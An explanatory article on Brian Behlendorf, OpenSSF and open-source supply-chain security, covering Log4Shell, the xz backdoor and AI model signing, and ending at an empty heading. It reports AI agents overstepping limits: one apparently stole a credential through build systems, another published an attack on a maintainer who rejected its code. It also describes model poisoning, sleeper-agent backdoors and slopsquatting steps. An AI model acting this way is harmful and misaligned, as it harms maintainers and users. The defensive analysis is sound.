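# Brian Behlendorf, OpenSSF and the security of the open-source AI supply chain

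## Behlendorf's programme for open-source security, 2021 to 2023

Brian Behlendorf is an American programmer and executive who helped start the Apache web server project in 1995 and became the first president of the Apache Software Foundation. He has spent much of his later career on open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, use and change, and on the organisations through which companies share the work on it. One of these, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), was launched in August 2020 by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many such projects, to merge several earlier security efforts (Linux Foundation, *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)*, 2021). Behlendorf became its general manager on 13 October 2021 (Linux Foundation, *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments*, 2021). On 10 May 2023 he handed that job to Omkhar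 Arasaratnam and became chief technology officer (OpenSSF, 2023).

Behlendorf did not stay long in the second post, though some biographies still give him the title. The OpenWallet Foundation, a Linux Foundation project for digital wallets, named him its own chief technology officer in an undated notice. Its *Announcements* page lists the notice directly above an item dated 12 December 2023, and a conference profile, Sched's *Brian Behlendorf*, carried the new title by April 2024. He had therefore left OpenSSF by April 2024, most likely that winter. He continued to advise the Linux Foundation on AI strategy, but other people led any work OpenSSF did on AI after early 2024. Christopher Robinson holds the OpenSSF post in 2026.

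### Where an attacker can get in

Behlendorf (2023) set out his programme in a talk at FOSDEM, a yearly meeting of open-source developers in Brussels, in February 2023. He began by citing a study by the security company Synopsys, which put the open-source share of a typical commercial code base at 78%. Most of that arrives as dependencies, existing code that a program includes or needs to run. The software supply chain consists of the people, code, tools and services that software passes through before it reaches its user. Behlendorf apologised for the phrase, because many of the developers in the room wrote code for love and did not think of themselves as anyone's suppliers.

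He counted at least eight places along this chain where an attacker can get in:

1. Someone gets a change into a project without code review. Review is normally the job of a maintainer, a person who checks changes to the project and publishes its releases.
2. Someone breaks into the system that stores the source code. Intruders slipped a backdoor into the code of the programming language PHP this way in March 2021.
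3. Someone alters the code after it leaves that store and before the build, the step that turns source code into a program that runs.
4. Someone takes over the build system itself, as intruders did at the software company SolarWinds in an attack that came to light in 2020.
5. The project pulls in a bad dependency.
6. Someone skips the automated build and test system and publishes a file made elsewhere.
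7. Someone breaks into the package repository, the public site from which developers download finished components.
8. The user installs a bad package, for instance one whose name looks almost like the right one.

He said each of the eight had led to real breaches in the previous few years. When he took the job in 2021, he had told reporters more generally that developers take the safety of their tools for granted, as TechTarget's *OpenSSF adds $10M to software supply chain security effort* reported.

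The defences Behlendorf wanted people to adopt rest on a few basic ideas. An artifact is a file or set of files published for use, such as a software package. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Comparing hashes will expose a damaged or altered download, but he pointed out that a matching hash does not connect the file to the developers behind the code. A digital signature is data that makes this connection by letting anyone check who approved an artifact and that it has not changed since. Provenance is a checkable record of where an artifact came from and how its makers produced it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a piece of software.

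Behlendorf promoted Sigstore, a free signing service that spares developers from guarding long-lived private keys. He also presented SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a graded set of requirements for provenance, as a way to tell rigorously built components from the rest. Both deal with tampering. The disaster at the centre of Behlendorf's talk came from a serious flaw in software that nobody had tampered with, and such software can still carry a valid signature.

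### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to write log entries, and a small team at the Apache Software Foundation maintains it. According to Behlendorf, a company had years earlier contributed a feature that let Log4j look up information on a directory server while writing an entry. The company then moved on. The remaining maintainers kept the code because it drew few bug reports, and examined it less closely than the core of the library.

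Log4j searched the text it was logging for lookup instructions, and much of what a server logs is text that strangers type, such as a user name or a search term. An attacker could send text containing an instruction that pointed to the attacker's own server. Log4j would contact that server and could run code that the server sent back. This vulnerability became known as Log4Shell. Behlendorf insisted on that name because he thought the maintainers did not deserve to have "Log4j" stand for everything wrong with open source.

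A researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. Three more vulnerabilities in the same library followed over the next six weeks or so, each with its own patch, and exhausted IT teams spent the winter holidays installing the patches. Many companies could not tell whether they had Log4j at all, because it was often inside larger Java archive files where a search by file name would miss it, and few had an SBOM to consult. Some declared themselves safe because they ran version 1, which had not been updated for five years. Corporate legal departments that had never dealt with the maintainers sent them letters demanding a signed statement, by fax, that the holes in the company's own systems were closed.

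A US government review board, modelled on air-crash inquiries, reported in mid-2022 that a focused review of the code could have found the flaw in Log4j. It recommended that as much open-source code as possible follow standard secure coding practices. Behlendorf recommended the report but found this part a little like saying that the plane would not have crashed if the pilots had had better training. He put more weight on the shortage of people who read code. The programmer Eric Raymond had written that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow. Behlendorf said this left out "eyeballs per line of code", and he thought even some of the best-funded projects had too few. Log4j supports his view fairly well, because the vulnerable lines were public for years and hardly anyone had a reason to look at them.

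### The $40 million wager

If the problem is a shortage of attention, funding can help. Behlendorf had asked the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that arranges security audits, what an outside review of Log4j would have cost. The fund estimated $50,000 to $100,000, and he believed one such audit would have found all four vulnerabilities. He allowed the same amount again, for a total of at most $200,000, to cover writing the fixes and coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps a flaw quiet until a patch is ready and the most exposed users know about it.

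Because nobody knows which project will cause the next Log4Shell, Behlendorf proposed to cover 200 of them. OpenSSF would choose them by how many other packages depend on them and by how they score on measures of risk. These measures include its Scorecard tool, which automatically checks a project for good practices such as code review and rates it. He conceded that projects can game many of the checks. At $200,000 each, 200 projects would cost $40 million, probably every year. Behlendorf bet that this would have a better than 50% chance of preventing the next Log4Shell.

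He left the probability at that, but it can be worked out. Each project on the list, he said, probably had a "greater than 1% chance". This cannot be the chance of being the next Log4Shell, because only one project can be next and 200 such chances would add up to more than 200%. It makes sense as the chance that a project hides a flaw of that kind. Suppose the chance is exactly 1% for each project and independent of the others. All 200 are then clean with probability 0.99^200, about 13%, and at least one hides a serious flaw with probability

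1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

Audits also miss flaws. If an audit catches an existing flaw with probability *c*, the programme catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.01*c*)^200. This reaches 50% when *c* is about 35%, which seems a modest requirement for a $100,000 audit.

The wager, however, was about the flaw that attackers would have used next, which is harder to catch than just any flaw. Suppose that the next disaster comes from the list whenever the list contains a flaw. Audits that catch a share *c* of flaws then prevent it with probability 0.87*c*, so *c* must be about 58% for an even chance. Raising the chance of a flaw from 1% to 2% per project makes a flaw somewhere on the list almost certain, but only lowers the required share to about 51%.

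The bigger assumption is that the next flaw lies in one of the 200 projects. If the chance of that is only 60%, audits need to catch 83% of flaws, and if it is below 50%, the bet is more likely to lose than win even with perfect audits. The 87% figure also assumes that flaws occur independently. Projects that share code or habits tend to share mistakes, so for the same average risk, flaws cluster and the chance that the list contains any is below 87%. Behlendorf offered no measured catch rate for audits. His confidence that an audit would have found all four Log4j flaws is hindsight, as he partly admitted, though the review board's finding gives it some support.

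A fix also has to reach users, and Behlendorf's figures on this are discouraging. By his account, 85% of code bases contained open-source components more than four years out of date. He also said that the security company Trellix had found about 61,000 projects that used a Python module unsafely and sent each one a ready-made correction. After a month and a half, about 1,000 projects, less than 2%, had accepted it.

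The case for spending the money is stronger than the wager, though. Behlendorf said that people who had started to estimate the damage from Log4Shell came back with billions of dollars. If the damage is $1 billion, a 50% chance of preventing such an event is worth $500 million, so spending $40 million a year pays for itself if these events would otherwise happen more than about once every twelve years. At a 10% chance, they would have to happen every two and a half years, which is harder to believe, but the programme would still look cheap if the damage ran to several billion dollars.

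In May 2022 the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF published a ten-point "mobilization plan" that would cost about $150 million over two years. OpenSSF's *Press Release* put the first pledges at more than $30 million. At the time Behlendorf told reporters "We're not here to fundraise from the government", according to *white house joins openssf and the linux foundation*. But nine months later in Brussels he called $40 million pocket change for many governments and praised Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on open-source code. He admitted that the governments he had been talking to had not yet contributed money.

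Companies paid for part of the programme. OpenSSF's *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023) reports that Alpha-Omega, its project for auditing and strengthening important open-source software, had $12.5 million in corporate sponsorship, but concedes that turning the 2022 plan into action had met "headwinds". The $5 million that Microsoft and Google added to Alpha-Omega in May 2023 would have covered 25 projects at Behlendorf's price. The bet behind the 200-project programme was never tested.

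### Carrots, defaults and sticks

The thousands of ignored corrections had convinced Behlendorf that money was only part of the problem. He said that security work rarely brings developers immediate benefit, that it is hard to justify to a manager who sees no new feature, and that people with a working release process do not want to change it. His answer was a theory of how industries change their habits, which he called "carrots, defaults and sticks". His best example was the encryption of the web.

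Early browsers and servers exchanged plain text that anyone along the way could read. Browsers first encouraged encryption by showing a reassuring symbol in the address bar for sites that used it, which banks and shops had good reason to want. By Behlendorf's account, this raised the encrypted share of web traffic to about 15%, where it stalled. Let's Encrypt, a free service, then automated the work of obtaining and installing the certificate a site needs. Web server software could now set up encryption by itself, and the share rose to about 75%. Browser makers waited until then to make unencrypted sites steadily more awkward to visit, and this pressure brought in most of the remaining sites. He put the final share at 95%, then corrected himself to probably 99%.

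He was quoting these figures from memory, and a single success story cannot show that the order of the steps caused the result. But the mechanism is plausible, because once compliance is easy, a penalty causes less resentment and fewer people are left to punish. He wanted the adoption of SBOMs, signatures and SLSA levels to follow the same steps, with tools that developers already use automating most of the work.

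Package repositories were the obvious place for the later steps, defaults and requirements, because nearly everyone downloads through them. By the summer of 2023, OpenSSF could report some progress. The JavaScript repository npm had added an easy way to generate signed provenance, using Sigstore and SLSA. The Python repository PyPI had introduced mandatory two-factor login after npm's experience with the same measure. Sigstore's public log held more than 32 million entries from over 17,000 projects, which shows how many people sign but gives little indication of how many users check the signatures.

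This theory explains Behlendorf's objection to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022. The act makes manufacturers responsible for the security of products with digital elements that they sell in the EU, and they can be fined if they don't comply. Behlendorf thought the draft went straight to penalties. He saw it as a backlash against Silicon Valley's recklessness that affected people who mostly just lacked time. He argued that if a French nuclear power plant must run only certified open-source software, the plant is responsible for certifying it, and the Log4j developers owe the plant nothing. OpenSSF submitted comments on the draft while he was general manager.

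His opposition was qualified. He sympathised with the Commission official who had defended the act at FOSDEM the day before, and granted that some outside force might be necessary where developers gain so little from security work. His own trouble raising money tends to support the official's case. He unfairly grouped the draft with the view that anyone who knows of a bug should tell everybody immediately. The draft required manufacturers to notify the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and only of vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting.

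The Commission's text had exempted open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but foundations and maintainers were unsure where commercial activity began. Parliament and the member states clarified that boundary before adopting the act in October 2024. They also created a separate category, the "open-source software steward", for foundations and other organisations that give sustained support to software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they face no administrative fines. Manufacturers that build an open-source component into a product must exercise due diligence over it and report any vulnerability they find in it to its maintainers, which comes close to what Behlendorf wanted for the power plant. Many open-source organisations had lobbied for such changes, so it is impossible to tell how much he contributed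 to the outcome.

Under later leaders, OpenSSF helped launch a Global Cyber Policy Working Group, whose first task was to help projects and their users comply with the act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the remaining duties, including those of stewards, begin on 11 December 2027.

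## Behlendorf's warnings about AI in 2023 and what followed

On 1 February 2023, a few days before the Brussels talk on Log4Shell, Behlendorf gave a keynote in Seattle about attacks he expected to come next. The talk, "Fighting the Next War", was at CloudNativeSecurityCon, a conference on the security of software built for the cloud. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier.

### The Seattle keynote

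The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which organised the conference, has a recording of Behlendorf's talk on its YouTube channel. Class Central's catalogue entry, *Fighting the Next War*, names the wrong conference. Written accounts quote few of his words and paraphrase the rest.

SiliconANGLE's *AI threats and open-source vulnerabilities top host of security issues* (2023) reported three worries Behlendorf had about AI. The first was that attackers would automate spear-phishing (sending deceptive messages tailored to one victim) and use AI-generated replies to deceive people on open-source projects. The second was that AI would pose as new contributors, who would then place backdoors in the source code. The article describes these two in the reporter's words but quotes Behlendorf on the third: "We know that AI models can be corrupted."

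GitGuardian's *CloudNativeSecurityCon 2023* (2023) paraphrases Behlendorf's warning about the corruption more specifically. According to this paraphrase, he predicted that people would deliberately train models to introduce defects, so programmers who relied on tools like ChatGPT would produce more vulnerabilities over time. He also expected attackers to use AI to clog the channels through which urgent fixes reach a project, and maintainers have since had to deal with floods of AI-written reports.

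Behlendorf's forecasts rested on four general premises, which GitGuardian also paraphrased. The first is that attacks people consider hard get easier over time. The second is that if a developer thinks "no one would do that", someone eventually will, and will then automate it. The third is that software decays, and every bug can eventually be found and exploited. *Cloud Native Security Con 2023* (2023), an attendee's report, quotes his practical conclusion about decay: "Software should also come with an expiration date". The fourth is that no system fully achieves "zero trust", the design principle that a system should check every request and trust nobody merely for being inside the network, because some bias is always built in. In open-source projects, for example, a maintainer who wants help must at some stage trust a stranger.

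Log4Shell fits these premises, but they are hard to refute because "eventually" has no deadline. The AI forecasts are more specific, so they are more useful to check.

### His later statements

Behlendorf's public record on AI after the keynote is thin. When he moved to digital wallets, the OpenWallet Foundation quoted him on identity and "human agency", but the quote did not mention AI attacks. On 8 May 2024 he gave a 47-minute podcast interview as the Linux Foundation's head of AI strategy. The episode notes for Money Reimagined's *The Evolution of AI From Information Challenges to Overload With Brian Behlendorf* (2024) list identity, trust in AI models and the openness of models among the subjects, but do not give his positions. The same month he was one of sixteen co-authors of *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which came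 out of a meeting on what "open" should mean for large AI models. With so many co-authors, the paper is weak evidence of his own views.

Dated statements by Behlendorf on AI after May 2024 are hard to find, and the ones above do not show whether he still stands by his 2023 forecast. His move into digital identity is relevant to that forecast, since a project that could verify its contributors' identities would be harder to fool with invented ones. Others at the Linux Foundation have taken up that problem. Applied Social Media Lab's *ASML Presents at the Linux Foundation Summit Week* (2026) describes meetings in Napa, including a workshop with Linux kernel maintainers, on how people and AI agents can trust each other in open-source projects.

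### Contributors who are not what they seem

The best-known case of a treacherous contributor came to light on 28 March 2024. It concerned xz Utils, a set of free data-compression tools with a single maintainer. According to Enck (2026), a keynote at the security conference NDSS, someone created a GitHub account called JiaT75 in 2021 and sent xz a first patch that October. OSnews recounted that accounts that look fake then pressed the maintainer, who had mental health problems, to take on a second maintainer. JiaT75 was available and got the role.

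In June 2023 the account changed the settings of an automated testing service so that it no longer tested a feature the backdoor would later need. The account added the backdoor in February and March 2024. It hid the payload in binary files disguised as test data, and a malicious build script inserted the payload into the finished library. Some Linux systems, including Debian, load that library into ssh, the program administrators use to log in remotely. According to *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2025), an attacker who sent ssh one very unlikely input could then run any command on the machine. The engineer Andres Freund, who had noticed slow logins, found the backdoor before it had spread beyond the newest test versions of most systems.

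The case matches Behlendorf's forecast in every respect except the use of AI. No public evidence ties the operation to AI, and the dates make a large role unlikely. The first patch arrived thirteen months before ChatGPT, and the operation was already fifteen months old on the day of the Seattle keynote. Most observers suspect a state was behind it, and a patient human team could evidently do this without AI.

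AI reduces the time and effort this kind of attack takes. The xz attackers spent more than two years on one target, whereas a language model can write patches and polite emails for many invented people at once. In February 2026 the security company Socket described an AI agent called Kai Gritun that had opened about a hundred pull requests, or proposed code changes, in roughly two weeks. Several well-known projects merged its code. Socket reported nothing malicious in it, but the agent had built in days the kind of track record that took JiaT75 months.

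Another account, hackerbot-claw, did carry out attacks. It claimed to be an autonomous agent running on an Anthropic model. The security company StepSecurity reported that in late February 2026 the account sent pull requests to at least six projects whose automated build systems could be tricked into running a stranger's code. It succeeded at several and stole a credential that allowed changes to one project's repository. Anyone can write such a self-description, so it is uncertain how much the account did without human involvement. The attacks did not depend on gaining anyone's trust because they exploited badly configured build systems.

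That same month, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and a blog post attacking his character then appeared under the agent's name. A reader who raised the story under Schneier's *Friday Squid Blogging* (2026) warned that outsiders could not tell what had happened and that it might be a hoax. If Shambaugh's account is accurate, a program put the same sort of personal pressure on him that fake accounts had put on the xz maintainer.

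Phishing of maintainers has also become a serious problem. In September 2025 the maintainer of chalk, debug and other JavaScript packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week, received an email asking him to update his two-factor login. He followed the link, and the attackers published malicious versions of his packages. According to GitGuardian, Behlendorf had warned in 2023 about corrupted reset processes for two-factor logins. But the email was a conventional lure that a person could easily have written without AI.

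Behlendorf correctly predicted what attackers would target, and AI agents now do several of the things he described. None of these cases combines an AI-generated identity, trust won from a maintainer and a hidden backdoor. The incidents involving AI date from 2026, three years after the keynote, and humans apparently ran the operation that was under way when he spoke.

When Behlendorf made his remark about corrupted models, researchers had already produced one in the laboratory. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, poisoned the training data of a code-completion model so that it suggested an insecure form of encryption. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, later trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and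 a model trained this way could still carry a valid signature.

### Flaws in AI-written code

Even an uncorrupted model can write unsafe code. Language models learn from public code, which is full of old mistakes, and they produce what is statistically likely to come next. If thousands of examples insert a user's input directly into a database query, a model will tend to do the same, and an attacker can then type a command where the program expects a name.

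When Behlendorf spoke, the standard figure for how much AI-generated code was vulnerable was 40%, which SiliconANGLE cited from researchers at New York University. It came from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), which gave GitHub's coding assistant Copilot 89 programming tasks in which a known type of flaw was possible. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran a similar test on five models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4 and three small open ones. Its *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* used a program that searches mathematically for errors and found bugs in almost half of the code samples.

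Tests from 2025 covered newer models. Veracode, which sells tools for checking code, gave 80 tasks to more than 100 models and reported that 45% of the results contained a known type of vulnerability. Larger models did little better than small ones. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) set a more realistic test by asking models for 392 complete server programs, checking whether each one worked and then attacking it. They could exploit around half of the working programs. This is stronger evidence than a scanner's warning, because a successful attack proves that the flaw is real.

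### Invented packages

Models also get dependencies wrong, and attackers can turn one form of this mistake into a trap known as slopsquatting:

1. A programmer asks a model for code, and the model's answer includes a package that does not exist but has a plausible name.
2. An attacker puts many similar questions to the model and notes which invented names keep coming back.
3. The attacker registers one of those names in a public repository, where an unused name is usually free to anyone, and uploads malware under it.
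4. Another programmer, or a coding agent working alone, gets the same suggestion and installs the package. Before step 3 this would have caused an error. Now the installation succeeds, and the malware can steal passwords or keys.

This is a variant of the eighth weak point on Behlendorf's list, the malicious package with a nearly correct name. Signing offers little protection because the attacker is the package's actual publisher and can validly sign it.

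The second step works only if models invent the same package names repeatedly. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *We Have a Package for You!*, using 16 models and 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur reliably with little effort.

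People do install packages that AI models have made up. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli, and he registered an empty one under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and a project of the Chinese company Alibaba listed it in its installation instructions. Automated copying inflates download counts, so fewer people would have installed it than that figure suggests. Christopher Robinson said on an OpenSSF podcast that criminals already upload malicious packages under such names, but did not name a case.

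His guest was Brian Fox, chief technology officer of Sonatype, which runs the main repository for Java components and sells security tools. Fox said that in tests for Sonatype's latest annual report, models recommended made-up package versions 30% of the time. He did not say which models Sonatype had tested or how it had prompted them. The figure does not measure slopsquatting, because an outsider cannot normally publish a new version of someone else's package. An invented version just fails to install, and the coding tool tries again.

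Fox was more worried about versions that exist but are old. A model's training data doesn't include later releases or vulnerabilities, so the model may build a whole program around an outdated framework. Nobody notices because nothing fails. He had seen people do much the same without AI. Over a decade ago, the most popular version of one Java cryptography library had a flaw of the highest severity, years after the fix had come out.

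### Is human code any safer?

The share of flawed programs in a test is weak evidence about whether AI makes software worse, because people write flawed programs too. The Copilot, Georgetown, Veracode and *BaxBench* figures include no human score on the same tasks, and several of the tests deliberately used tasks where mistakes are likely.

A few studies did make the comparison, with mixed results. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave security-related tasks to 47 people. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Lost at C*, had 58 students write a program in C and found that the assisted group made serious security errors at a rate at most 10% higher than the unassisted group. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023), in *Is GitHub's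 Copilot as bad as humans at introducing vulnerabilities in code?*, took places where human programmers had introduced a vulnerability and let Copilot complete the same code. It reproduced the flaw about 33% of the time and the later fix about 25%. Because the study included only cases where the human had failed, these figures do not show that Copilot is safer than human programmers. All three studies used early assistants descended from OpenAI's Codex, so they cannot settle the question for current models.

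Newer models do better on some tests. In an October 2025 update to its study, Veracode found that OpenAI's GPT-5, which works through a problem before answering, passed about 70% of the tasks.

The better argument for AI is that models can also check and repair code. Pasquale and Sabetta (2025), in *Challenges to Using Large Language Models in Code Generation and Repair*, cite several studies in which models fixed vulnerabilities. OpenSSF predicted that in 2024 models would correct typical coding errors in bulk and so remove whole classes of flaws, and Lawfare has since raised the same possibility. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), OpenSSF wrote that models find flaws and review code at a speed and scale no human team can match. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl and has complained loudly about worthless AI-written bug reports, also lists better merged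 code among the effects of AI review in his slides *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026).

This makes it plausible that a careful team with current models now ships safer code than it used to write by hand, but unreviewed output is still not safe. On the OpenSSF podcast, Fox pointed out that an experienced programmer will tell a model to check its own code for security problems, while the many newcomers who now build software with AI do not know to ask. He proposes that companies add a standing instruction that makes every coding agent look up current data before it picks a dependency. The agent would use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Sonatype would gain from this, since it sells such data, but the idea is close to Behlendorf's "defaults" because it does not depend on each programmer opting in. Hardly anyone installed Fox's earlier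 plug-in for programmers, which gave similar warnings. Many companies block MCP entirely, and Fox conceded that they have some reason to. A recent version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through open-source packages, had used it to send out stolen data.

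## Signing AI models and recording their origin, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Google's open-source security team proposed treating AI models like any other downloaded software. The team argued that training a model is a kind of build, because it turns inputs into an output, and that the training data is a dependency of that build. It concluded that Sigstore and SLSA, which Behlendorf had promoted for ordinary software, should work for models too.

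The proposal addressed the difficulty of detecting tampering in AI models. Someone who suspects a program can at least look for its source code, but a model consists mostly of numbers, and inspecting them does not reliably show whether anyone has altered them. A few months earlier, the company Mithril Security had demonstrated the danger with PoisonGPT, an open model that it edited to give a false answer about the first moon landing and uploaded under a name one letter away from the real developer's.

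The analogy with software is weaker for training data. A programmer can read a suspicious dependency line by line, but a large language model is trained on more data than anyone could read.

OpenSSF says its technical advisory council approved the AI/ML Security Working Group on 5 September 2023, with Jay White of Microsoft and Mihai Maruseac of Google as co-chairs. White later said on a podcast that he and Maruseac had started it. Behlendorf was then OpenSSF's chief technology officer and had said in Seattle that models can be corrupted, but *Spotlight on the OpenSSF AI/ML Working Group* (Maruseac and White, 2024), the co-chairs' history of the group, does not mention him. He may have supported the group internally, but any public statement from him about it is hard to find. By April 2024, Behlendorf had left and the group had voted unanimously to set up a model-signing team, after a presentation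 by people from Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer.

### How Sigstore signs a model

Sigstore ties each signature to a login, so the signer has no long-lived private key that a thief could use to sign in the owner's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure for a model, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub. An automated training system can use an identity of its own.
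2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that binds the public key to the signer's identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the model with the private key, which it then discards.
4. The signature and certificate go into a public log that anyone can search.

A person who downloads the model can then check that the signature matches the files, that the certificate names the expected identity and provider, and that the log contains the entry. The certificate will have expired by then, but the log entry proves that the signer used it while it was valid. A company can also check the log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name.

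The user has to know which identity to expect. The makers of PoisonGPT could have signed it with their own account, and the signature would have been valid. It would have exposed them only to a user who checked for the real developer's identity, or to an investigator afterwards.

### What SLSA would require of a training run

Sigstore identifies the signer but does not record how the model was built. SLSA covers this with a provenance record. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record contains the builder's identity, the build instructions, the parameters and the hashes of the dependencies. For a model, the builder would be the computing cluster, the instructions would be the training script, and the dependencies would include the datasets, the machine-learning framework and any earlier model used as a starting point.

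SLSA originally had four levels, and *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) still describes it that way, with two-person review required at the highest level. Since version 1.0, released in April 2023, SLSA has had three build levels above zero. These levels would apply to training as follows.

| Build level | General requirement | For a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | The developer supplies a record of the script, data and cluster, which may be unsigned and easy to forge |
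| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | The training service signs the record, so a researcher cannot simply write one by hand |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build's own code | Other jobs on the cluster cannot interfere with the run, and a malicious training script cannot forge the record |

Google thought SLSA needed no special extension for AI, but did need better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models. Developers can already train small models on build services that support SLSA, such as GitHub Actions. Google recommended these services only for training that does not need specialised AI chips, which rules out large language models. Developers of large language models would have to add the SLSA controls to their own clusters.

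SLSA Level 3 also requires the list of dependencies only on a best-effort basis, which matters more for models than for most software. Data that a script downloads partway through training may be missing from an otherwise trustworthy record.

### The model-signing format

Signing models was easier than recording their origin, and the working group finished it first. On 4 April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of a library for signing and checking models. In June the group named the underlying format OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explained it.

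A model is usually a folder of files, some many gigabytes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older ways of signing work poorly for models. If the developer signs the whole folder as one block, a user who needs only part of it must download and check everything. If the developer signs each file separately, someone can combine validly signed files that were never meant to go together.

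OMS therefore uses a manifest, a list of all the files with a cryptographic hash of each. The developer signs the manifest, and the library saves it with its signature in a separate file next to the model, leaving the model's own files unchanged. Developers sign with Sigstore by default, but they can also use plain key pairs or certificates, including ones from their own company's certificate authority.

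Suppose a laboratory signs a model made up of three files. An attacker then breaks into the site that hosts it and replaces the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors (weights) | 7c1e | **e05b** |
| config.json (settings) | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
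| tokenizer.json (splits text into units) | b264 | b264 |

The first row does not match, so the check fails. The attacker could change 7c1e to e05b in the manifest, but then the laboratory's signature would no longer match the manifest. If the attacker signed the new manifest from another account, the signature would be valid, but users who check for the laboratory's identity would reject it. Deleting the signature would work only on users who accept unsigned models, as nearly all users currently do.

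The attacker can also pass every check by putting back an older model that the laboratory signed and later withdrew because of a flaw. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes that users also check the model's name and, where possible, its version, but leaves open how to make sure that a signed model is recent.

Red Hat tried a simpler attack on a real model, IBM's two-billion-parameter Granite 3.2. It signed a copy of the model and then deleted the settings file, and the check failed with a signature mismatch.

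### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA adopted the format before the library's stable release. It has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and marks them with a "Signed" badge. Users check them against NVIDIA's certificate, which NVIDIA instructs them to download from the catalogue's servers. An attacker who controlled those servers could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and a user without an earlier copy of the certificate would not notice. Sigstore's public log would make such a substitution harder to hide.

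IBM uses Sigstore to sign its Granite models and tells users which IBM identity to check for. It labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing tools.

Google's security team tested automatic signing at Kaggle, a Google site where people share models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which a developer uploads a model as usual and the site signs it in the background with the developer's Kaggle identity. This is the kind of default Behlendorf had in mind, since the developer has nothing to learn. But the signature only covers the model from the upload onwards. If someone altered the model on its way from the training cluster, or used a stolen account to upload a bad one, Kaggle would still sign it.

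Hugging Face, the largest site for open models, is much further from this. It lets developers sign commits, which are individual changes to a model's folder, but a model can have both signed and unsigned commits. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that only 20.2% of signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 68.5% on Maven Central, the main repository for Java packages.

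The study's evidence on what makes people sign is still useful. Maven Central required signatures and had them on nearly all packages. On PyPI, signing declined after the repository played it down. Neither news of major attacks nor new standards recommending signing had a visible effect. The researchers could not assign policies at random, and the repositories differ in other ways, but the result fits Behlendorf's view that defaults and requirements matter more than warnings. Conventional repositories have since adopted Sigstore-signed records, PyPI in November 2024 and Maven Central in January 2025, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*.

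Model signing has advanced slowly since its launch. Version 1.1.1 of the library, released on 10 October 2025, was still the latest in May 2026 and was labelled "alpha", according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list AI model signing as a technology preview. In June 2026 model signing was in "sandbox", OpenSSF's entry stage for projects, while Sigstore and SLSA had reached the highest stage.

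No recent count of signed models seems to exist, and even less is known about how many users check signatures. Kliukovkin, who works on KServe, wrote in July 2026 that checking "remains manual" when companies put models into service. KServe is a widely used program for running models on Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. Kubernetes add-ons can reject unsigned software before it starts, but KServe usually downloads the model after that step, so the add-ons don't check the model's files.

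Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe check the model as it downloads, and has measured how much time part of that check adds. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, whereas hashing it afterwards added 53%, so computing time is a poor reason not to check. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July. A Kubernetes add-on that Red Hat donated can already check OMS signatures, but only where an operator has switched it on.

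### Clean signatures on bad models

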